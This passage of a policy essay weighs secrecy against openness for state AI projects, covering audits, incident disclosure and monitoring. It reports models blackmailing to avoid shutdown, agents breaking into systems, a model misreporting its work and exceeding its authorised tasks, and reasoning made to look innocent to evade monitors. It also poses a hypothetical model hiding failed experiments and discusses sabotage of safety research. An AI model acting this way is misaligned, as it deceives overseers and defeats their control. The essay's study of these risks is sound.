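A halt could also slow the research needed to end it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a common argument for racing, which is that results from weaker systems may not apply to stronger ones, and that stronger systems can do some of the alignment research themselves. Anthropic argued in 2023 that many serious safety problems might appear only in systems near human ability. Researchers can partly get around this by training a flaw into a weaker model and studying it, but they can't be sure that a flaw that arises naturally in a stronger model would behave the same way.

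In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) raises another serious objection to stopping alone. He considers defence against other AI systems the strongest reason to keep training much smarter models quickly, because defenders need them to secure computer networks and respond to rogue agents. This objection has less force against a halt that covers everyone, since there would be fewer new attackers to defend against. Pachocki himself hopes for voluntary slowdowns and wants governments to make international coordination a top priority.

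If alignment proves too hard to solve, total secrecy could keep that discovery from rival projects. If a classified project found that nobody could align its system and quietly stopped, its rivals would carry on without knowing what it had learned. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that its role in a pessimistic scenario would be to gather evidence and sound the alarm. A state project would need permission to do that, and its rivals would have to believe that the warning was not a trick to slow them down.

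### What supporters and critics of secrecy assume

Leopold Aschenbrenner's case for locking down AI laboratories, in *Situational Awareness*, did not assume that alignment was easy. In *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023), he had called aligning superhuman systems a real, unsolved problem and complained that OpenAI's team working on it had only about seven people. He thought researchers could solve the problem but feared what would happen if they had to do so during a close race with China.

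His argument for security depends on what the leader does with its lead. He expected AI systems to start automating AI research, after which progress could be extremely fast. If China stole the weights just before that point, the United States would have no time to spare for safety. A two-year lead might let the American project slow down at the most dangerous stage, but a two-month lead would not.

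The model can include this effect by letting secrecy reduce *f*. If an open project has a 60% chance of a dangerous flaw, a secret one would have to use its extra time to cut that chance to about 33% for the two to be equally safe. That is possible if safety research depends mainly on time, but much less likely if it depends mainly on people with different ideas, or if the project's leaders use the extra time to build a more powerful system.

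Aschenbrenner also assumed that *h* was high. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote his claim that superintelligence will give "a decisive economic and military advantage" and that the free world's survival is at stake. They question whether the first state to build AGI could dominate the rest. If it couldn't, theft by a rival would be less catastrophic, and the case for secrecy would be weaker.

Daniel Kokotajlo opposes secret training in the AI Futures Project essay, based on different estimates. He divides alignment failures into those that lead a system to stop people from noticing or fixing them, and those that do not. He thinks a single failure of the first kind could be catastrophic once people have trusted a very capable system with wide access, and he expects at least a few such failures in a hurried project.

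He also guesses how a secret project would turn out. He gives a 15% chance that its most powerful systems have acquired goals their developers did not intend, and another 15% that they have the right goals but lose them when conditions change. He gives 5% to systems whose concepts differ slightly but importantly from those of their makers, and 5% to systems whose intended goals have disastrous side effects. In each case, he expects the people in charge not to realise it. These guesses add up to 40%, which corresponds to *fu* in the model, so *f* would have to be at least 40% even if the insiders missed every flaw. That is far above the break-even point of about 6% for such a project.

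Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner both consider alignment unsolved, and their disagreement is only partly about it. They disagree more about whether secrecy preserves a useful lead and whether a small group would use that lead well.

### Evidence from recent models

The most encouraging evidence comes from companies' tests of their own models. Leike describes automated audits in which one AI system puts another in a tempting situation, such as telling it that it will soon be shut down unless it harms someone, and a third judges how the tested system responds. On this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, behaved much better than the company's models from May, and Claude Opus 4.5, released in November, behaved better still.

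Fairly simple interventions produced some of these gains. In tests, earlier models were often willing to blackmail people to avoid being shut down. Anthropic added some training examples aimed at this behaviour, and it almost disappeared from the tests from Sonnet 4.5 onwards. Leike calls the audits very imperfect, and some models could tell they were being tested, but he thinks this awareness explains only a small part of the improvement.

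Results like these have changed some researchers' minds. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job in December 2025 because he thought current methods would be enough. In January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%.

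Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that looks for weaknesses in its alignment methods, agrees that current models are fairly well aligned. But he argues in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that developers have not yet faced the problems that would make alignment hard. People can still read what a model has done and judge whether it was acceptable, but they may not be able to do that with a system much smarter than they are. The misaligned models that researchers have found so far also revealed their misalignment, often by writing down their bad intentions.

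Hubinger worries most about training models on long tasks in the real world, such as running a business. Doing well at these tasks requires gathering resources and influence, and training may strengthen a model's tendency to seek them. If the model developed aims of its own, it might hide them during training. In early 2024 he put the chance of a catastrophe happening this way at 20–25%. Developers had done little training of this kind by the time of his 2025 essay, so the good audit results hardly test his concern.

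In a discussion of *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Garriga-Alonso replied that developers can learn from repeated failures, as engineers do when a bridge falls. Progress has been gradual, so he does not expect one new model to be able to take over the world. He also thinks each aligned model can help supervise a slightly smarter successor. Hubinger agreed that such supervision was the main hope but pointed out that a misaligned model would not need to take over by itself. If developers used it for safety research, it could sabotage the work and give its successor its own aims. A secret project that replaced human reviewers with AI systems would be especially vulnerable to such sabotage.

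OpenAI's experience in 2026 is mixed. In his essay of 6 September, Pachocki described GPT-6 Astra as significantly better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But he concluded from the July attack on Hugging Face that training works unevenly. The agents still followed a rule against manipulating people, yet they broke into computer systems in ways that violated the spirit of their other training.

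He also warned that OpenAI was losing some of its ability to monitor models by reading their written reasoning. Newer models mix that reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and developers have to supervise those messages. A model that learns to please a supervisor may also learn to make its reasoning look more innocent, which makes monitoring less reliable. The models are also getting better at controlling what they write in their reasoning, and can do more without writing anything down. In the risk model, *u* may rise as systems improve, even for insiders with full access. Pachocki concluded that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer.

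Later that month, OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor, sometimes gave an inaccurate account of what it had done, and went beyond its authorised tasks without asking. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model was better at completing complex tasks but sometimes used outside tools or services even when this could be unsafe.

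The cancellation is evidence that new models won't always be better aligned than the last. It is also evidence that a developer's own staff can find a serious problem and act on it, as the hard but solvable case requires. A secret project might have acted differently. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users, and a project that used its model only internally would have no release to cancel.

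*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*, an essay from March 2026, argues that models are becoming more aligned as they become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. This view fits most of this evidence, but it does not show which of the three cases applies to systems much more capable than today's.

The main obstacle is that passing a test is weak evidence of safety if the test would miss the flaw. Suppose a system has a 50% chance of containing a dangerous flaw, and it then passes a thorough examination that never fails a sound system. If the examination misses 20% of flaws, the chance of a flaw falls to 17%. If it misses 95%, as in the third case, the chance falls only to 49%. Anthropic made the same point in 2023 when it warned that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until someone builds very powerful systems.

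### A project that keeps checking

A government may have to choose a policy while experts still disagree about how hard alignment is. In the risk model, total risk rises linearly with *f*, so an uncertain government needs only its average estimate of *f*. If it thinks *f* is either 5% or 60%, it should prefer openness once it gives the harder case more than about a 21% chance. Many researchers put the chance higher than that, but the threshold is only as reliable as the other numbers in the model.

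A government could reduce the risk by learning how hard alignment is before choosing a policy. Suppose it gives the harder case a 20% chance. If it has to choose without knowing which case is true, its best option is secrecy, which leaves a total risk of about 10.8%. If it could find out first and pick the better policy for each case, the risk would fall to 8.1%.

Hastings-Woodhouse sets out a plan for a centralised American project, though her report takes no position on whether the government should start one. A priority for the project would be to continually assess whether it was on course to align systems smarter than people. Persistent deception or reward hacking would be a sign that alignment was hard, while remedies that kept working as models grew would suggest it was easier. If the evidence was bad enough, she says, the project's leaders should be ready to give up the goal of building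 AGI quickly.

Her plan would stop work at set points until the technical staff had made a safety case. Four possible checkpoints are:

1. before the main training run begins;
2. after that run, before further training shapes the model's behaviour;
3. before staff use the model inside the project;
4. before the model gets more data, computing power or access to other systems.

At each one, a civilian board of technical experts would have to approve the next step by more than a simple majority. Congress would give the board's decisions legal force. A team separate from the people managing the risk would estimate the chance of catastrophe. Any technical employee could have a training run briefly halted through a designated colleague, but extending the pause would require more senior approval. This would let a saboteur cause brief delays, but Hastings-Woodhouse thinks the danger of acting too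 late may justify that.

She doubts that anyone will know how to make a complete safety case for very advanced models before it becomes possible to train them, so she expects pauses. Pausing would be easier if rivals paused too. Her plan therefore includes a team to develop ways of verifying international limits on AI, such as controls built into chips. The team could work outside the core project with lower security clearances and cooperate with foreign researchers.

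Unlike competing companies, a single national project could set common limits without fearing that a less careful domestic competitor would overtake it, though it would still face foreign competitors. It might also struggle to find a qualified board. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most had not heard of basic concepts in catastrophic AI risk.

Starting in secret preserves some flexibility, since a government can declassify information later but cannot take back what it has published. However, a secret project may not notice when it should open up. If 30% of its models have dangerous flaws and its reviewers catch half of those models, they will find flaws in only 15% of all models. Leaders who took 15% as the true rate would think the project was just below the 17% break-even point when it was well above it.

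The project could partly correct for this by planting flaws in test models without telling the reviewers, as Anthropic did when it asked teams to find a model's hidden objective. If the reviewers found only half of the planted flaws, the leaders could double the 15%. But natural flaws may be harder to find than planted ones, especially if the system is trying to hide them, so the corrected figure could still be too low.

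## Can a project hide the dangerous parts and open the rest?

A government could use partial disclosure, publishing some kinds of information about an AI project while keeping others secret. This works best for information that helps people check the project but is of little use to anyone who wants to copy or misuse its system.

### What each kind of information is worth

The table compares what different people would gain from the six things a project can hide.

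| Information | What a rival or criminal gains | What an outside reviewer gains | Better default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | A working copy that nobody can recall | Freedom to run any test, including on the model's internal activity | Secret |
| Algorithmic insights | Cheaper or better models, for a rival with chips | An explanation of how training may have caused a flaw | Secret for training methods, open for safety methods |
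| Level of capability | A target to match and a clue to how much time is left | Warning of which dangers to test for | Contested |
| Safety findings and incidents | Occasionally a recipe for an attack | Evidence of what goes wrong, and a chance to challenge the explanation | Open, without working attack details |
| Decisions and who makes them | Names of people to bribe or pressure | A way to tell whether leaders follow their own rules | Open for rules and reasons, secret for most names |
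| The project's existence | A reason to spy or race, if the rival didn't already know | Knowledge that there is something to review | Open |

Model weights are the clearest case for secrecy, because a thief needs the file but a reviewer can learn a great deal without a copy. Reviewers can question the model remotely or examine its internal activity on the project's own machines. A government can widen this access without publishing anything, either by giving more reviewers security clearances or by using confidential computing, in which protected hardware runs a test without revealing the weights to the tester.

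The case for keeping training methods secret is also strong, even though rivals may rediscover them within months. Reviewers sometimes need training records to explain a flaw, but a small team of inspectors can read them on site.

Safety methods are different, because a rival that uses them becomes less likely to lose control of its own system. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes alignment practices, which shape a model's behaviour, from safeguards, which catch particular violations. Publishing an alignment practice, such as training a model on written principles, generally doesn't reveal a specific weakness, but publishing a monitor's design might reveal one that a spy or a misaligned model could exploit.

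Rules for making decisions are among the safest things to publish. Knowing which board must approve a training run doesn't help anyone build a better model, but it lets outsiders ask whether the board approved one. The project would also have to acknowledge that it exists in order to publish incident reports in its own name.

### Why capability levels are contested

Bostrom thought openness about capabilities would have mixed effects. It would help societies prepare for new dangers and direct money to safety research when it was most needed. It would also help a government see when to take control of a private project, and it might intensify a race. Charnock and colleagues add that if a developer revealed that it was moving much of its computing power to internal research, competitors might feel forced to do the same.

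In a mathematical model called *Racing to Ruin*, more transparency can make a race worse before it makes it better. According to Clark's (2026) summary in *Import AI 468*, two companies develop a technology that becomes more likely to cause a permanent disaster as it advances. Each would prefer to stop only after confirming that the other has stopped. When news travels faster, a company loses less by waiting for this confirmation. At intermediate levels of trust, better monitoring can therefore remove the outcome in which both stop early, and only very fast detection restores it. When trust is low, the companies race until the disaster happens.

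In this model, transparency means seeing whether a competitor has stopped, which test scores don't show. A state that published its scores to reassure a rival would still have to let the rival check what its data centres were doing.

As a compromise, a project could announce when a model crosses a danger threshold, such as being able to carry out a serious cyberattack unaided, without revealing how far past the threshold it is or how it was trained. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic published detailed test results for its Mythos model, including a large jump in hacking ability, before releasing it, so a developer can disclose a good deal about capability without releasing the model. But rivals would learn that the threshold is within reach, and similar knowledge alone may have helped other companies copy the first reasoning models.

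### Proposals for partial disclosure

Bostrom proposed letting outsiders contribute to a project's safety work and supervise its plans and goals, while the project kept its code and scientific methods secret in the final stages. He thought outside help might improve safety more than performance. Developers find out quickly if a system can't do a task, but they can believe for a long time that an unsafe system is safe. Outsiders may also care more about safety, which benefits everyone, than about making one project's system more powerful.

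He considered letting a project start open and become secret later, since most early findings would have spread by then anyway. But rivals know the project can change its policy. They can't treat its early openness as a promise to share the benefits of advanced AI, so they still have a reason to race.

In the AI Futures Project essay, Daniel Kokotajlo proposes that companies disclose much more. Once a company's models reached set scores on certain tests, it would have to keep a public leaderboard of its best internal results. It would publish a safety case, keep it up to date and invite comments, and employees could criticise it in public without asking permission. He also wants to give ten thousand or more outside researchers monitored access, while keeping the weights secret.

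The same few people would still make the decisions, but they would hear from a much wider range of critics. Kokotajlo admits that some dangerous people would learn things sooner, and thinks project leaders will exaggerate this risk. A state project would find the rule on employees harder to follow than a company would, because staff with security clearances usually need approval before they write about their work. The project could let them comment freely on anything in the published safety case, but they might reveal secrets by explaining why they disagreed with it.

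*Private Capabilities, Public Alignment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes that state AI projects publish the code, training procedures and tests they use for alignment, along with the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. Other people would have to reproduce the results before the state could deploy the system. An independent body similar to NIST, the US standards agency, would decide what counts as alignment research, and projects would have to disclose alignment failures. The post concedes that agencies won't do this voluntarily, and calls for legislatures to require it before national security exemptions become entrenched.

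Several proposals from 2026 concern AI systems that do AI research. Such systems could speed up a project while leaving people with less understanding of it. *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that evidence about this trend depends on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking how researchers spend their time, how much research spending goes on capital such as computers, and how often AI systems subvert the work.

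The think tank IFP, the Institute for Progress, groups the information it wants into five categories:

- general AI capabilities and the science behind them;
- capabilities that matter for automating AI research;
- how far each company has automated its own research;
- how companies manage the risks, and what incidents occur;
- the documents that describe how a company wants its models to behave.

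IFP favours publishing most of this, except some details of new breakthroughs, especially where foreign companies lack the same knowledge. It suggests sharing particularly sensitive information only with the government. Publishing scientific and research data would stay voluntary, but Congress would require disclosures about risk management and model behaviour, incident reports, and protection for whistleblowers. One bill it discusses, the FRONTIER Act of July 2026, would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and to report regularly and confidentially on the risks of models they use internally.

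OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) argues that disclosing risks, incidents and safeguards is necessary but not enough, because people also need to know how the most capable systems are speeding up research inside the laboratories. Anthropic publishes some figures on its automation, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that Anthropic has not proposed thresholds at which those figures would trigger limits. Without thresholds, a project could continue unchanged even if its quarterly reports showed that people were reviewing less and less of its work.

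### Does safety research stay separate from capability?

*Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* claims that a state loses almost nothing by publishing alignment methods, because they don't help anyone train larger models. Its author concedes that some methods improve both safety and capability. The best-known example is training a model on people's ratings of its answers, which makes it both more useful and better behaved. Where possible, the author would publish these methods without the details that improve capability. Otherwise, the author would publish them anyway and accept a small loss.

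The lead a project loses by publishing a training method depends on how much the method improves efficiency. If rivals' training becomes six times as efficient each year, a published method that makes it 5% more efficient saves them about ten days. One that makes it 50% more efficient saves them nearly three months, which could be half of the leader's advantage. A project should estimate the gain before it publishes, although this may be hard for a new technique.

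An alignment method can also help a rival without improving its model's scores. A general may keep an AI system away from weapons because it is unreliable. If a published technique made the system obey orders consistently, the general would lose that reason for caution. There would be fewer accidents, but the rival would be better armed.

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, examine how much such side effects matter when states work together. They consider four areas: verification (checking claims, for example about how much computing a project used), protocols (such as a shared definition of an AI incident), infrastructure (such as common software or computers) and evaluations (testing what systems can do and how safe they are). They rate the risks as follows.

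| Area | Advances AI capability worldwide | Helps the rival catch up or get ahead | Exposes other sensitive information | Creates an opening for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

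Protocols carry little risk because they mostly contain what everyone already knows. Verification can also be designed to limit what each side reveals. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries photographed each other's territory from aircraft using sensors with an agreed resolution, so each knew in advance how much the others could see. But a state that helps build a verification system could hide a flaw in it and later use that flaw to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such systems publicly and paying people who find flaws.

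Evaluations are riskier to share because testers try to get the best possible performance out of a model. Researchers found that telling a language model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and some developers now build that instruction into their products. So a government that shares its best methods for testing dangerous abilities may also be sharing ways to increase them.

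These ratings are the researchers' judgements, not measurements. They also leave out the hardest case, since none of the four areas covers the training methods that make a model aligned. And they concern cooperation between governments, whereas a published method would reach criminals too, so a low rating doesn't prove that publication is safe.

In the early 1960s the United States gave its enemy, the Soviet Union, basic designs for permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. Bucknall and colleagues say this was possible partly because the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. An AI project can't assume that its alignment methods will be as easy to separate from the rest of the system.

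### Reports that reveal too much or too little

A convincing safety case needs details. If a project claims that its monitor would catch a model sabotaging its research, readers will want to know what the monitor looks for, but that information could also help someone evade it. Publications that are harmless individually can also reveal a secret when combined. Executive Order 13526 lets officials classify a collection of unclassified facts for this reason, a legitimate power that they could easily overuse.

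Charnock and colleagues recommend a general public report and a detailed confidential one for regulators and trusted evaluators. The public then has to trust the evaluators about the steps the public report leaves out. Evaluators can still find problems under this arrangement. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring AI agents and discovered several new weaknesses.

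Giving thousands of researchers access creates another risk, that someone could use the model's answers to copy it. If each of Kokotajlo's ten thousand researchers asked 1,600 questions, they would match the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic accuses Chinese developers of taking from Claude. A foreign intelligence service that controlled a hundred of their accounts could collect only 160,000 exchanges at that rate. Strict limits on each account would therefore reduce the risk of copying, but they would also hinder honest researchers looking for rare failures. A criminal may need only a few questions to get one dangerous answer, so the project would still have to block such answers.

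Projects may also publish only the results that make them look good. If a model fails five of ten safety tests and the project reports only the five it passed, readers will see a perfect record. The project could prevent this by publishing a list of planned tests before running them and then reporting every result, but staff could still choose easy tests. Charnock and colleagues cite a concern that compulsory publication would discourage developers from examining themselves closely, because they would have to disclose whatever they found.

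METR ran into the limits of selected information when it assessed internal models at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in 2026. One of its staff writes on the blog Planned Obsolescence that METR had to justify each question in advance by tying it to the risk of misalignment. It couldn't simply ask a company to describe its training in detail, so it had little chance of discovering dangers it hadn't already thought of. A friend of the author compared this to inspecting a building's security without its plans, by asking whether anyone knew of an unlocked door. The companies could also remove information from the report, and for months only a small group at METR could discuss the evidence. When the group finally spoke to other experts, considerations came up that it had missed.

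The author prefers the "total research transparency" in Plan A, a later proposal from the AI Futures Project for a deal between the United States and China. Researchers everywhere could see nearly everything a company's own researchers see, including its training code, but nobody could copy the weights. Nobody would have to decide in advance which facts matter. However, this would also give away the training methods a secret project most wants to keep, so the United States would lose much of its lead. A state is unlikely to accept that unless its rival does the same and each can check that the other has complied.

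Even honest reports can come too late. Suppose five other developers each start a training run every two months, and every run has the same hidden flaw. If a project waits 15 days to warn them, one or two more runs will have started. After 90 days there will be seven or eight, and after a year about 30. Charnock and colleagues want reports on internal models every 90 days, or sooner if the way a developer uses them changes significantly. That is fast enough for describing general practice but slow for reporting an accident. California's SB 53 gives companies 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But according to IFP, neither that law nor New York's RAISE Act would have required OpenAI to disclose an incident like the Hugging Face attack.

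### A model that deceives its testers

Suppose a state project tests a new model on 1,000 research tasks before letting its staff use it. In 30 of them, the model hides a failed experiment and reports success. The project's automatic monitor catches 24 of these cases, and staff find the other six by checking the results. The project could handle this information as follows.

| Item | Who should get it, and when | Cost of this choice |
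|---|---|---|
| The fact that it happened | The safety board and congressional overseers within 24 hours; other developers within days; the public within 15 days | Rivals learn that the project has a capable research model; a false alarm damages trust |
| What the model did, and how often | The same people at the same times | Pressure to stop the project before it understands the problem |
| The 1,000 tasks | Cleared reviewers immediately; the public after the project stops using them | Few people can repeat the test |
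| The monitor's design | Cleared reviewers only; the public learns its general type and that it missed at least six cases | Most outsiders can't look for gaps in it |
| The cause in training | Cleared reviewers immediately; the public within 90 days, through a demonstration on a weaker model | Weeks of work, during which others may repeat the mistake |
| The remedy | Everyone, once reviewers have confirmed it on new tests | Rivals can use their own systems sooner |
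| The decision to stop or continue | Overseers before work resumes; the public within 15 days, with reasons | Delay and political conflict |
| The weights | Nobody outside; reviewers test the model on the project's machines | Reviewers depend on the project for access |

The tasks should stay secret for a while because later models might learn from published copies and recognise the test. The monitor's result is less sensitive than its design. Knowing that the monitor missed six of the 30 known cases doesn't show anyone how to evade it, but it does help a reviewer judge how well it works. The true miss rate may be higher than one in five, since the staff may have overlooked other cases that the monitor also missed.

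The cause of the deception is harder to release. If it came from a secret training method, a full explanation would reveal that method to rivals. The project could instead try to produce the same behaviour in an open-weight model using ordinary methods, and publish that experiment. Outside researchers have reproduced emergent misalignment in an open model from Alibaba, so this is sometimes possible. But if the behaviour appears only in very capable models, the project has to choose between giving other developers a vague warning and giving up part of its lead. A warning that names the kind of reward that caused the problem might be enough for those developers to check their own training.

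Releasing the remedy too early could do harm. Training the model against the 30 known examples might teach it to hide its failures better, and other developers would then copy a method that only made the problem harder to see. New tests reduce this danger if someone other than the remedy's designers writes them.

The head of the project shouldn't decide alone what to withhold, because every item in the table could embarrass the director. Each item could become public on its due date unless the safety board gave the congressional overseers a written reason for delay. Mistakes would still happen, and the board couldn't take back a detail it released by accident.

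A rival might use the resulting pause to catch up, or suspect that the announcement was a trick to slow it down. The experiment on the open-weight model would help, because the rival's own scientists could repeat it without trusting anyone in the project. If the rival was using similar methods and was six months behind, its scientists could then look for the same behaviour in their own system before it became as capable.
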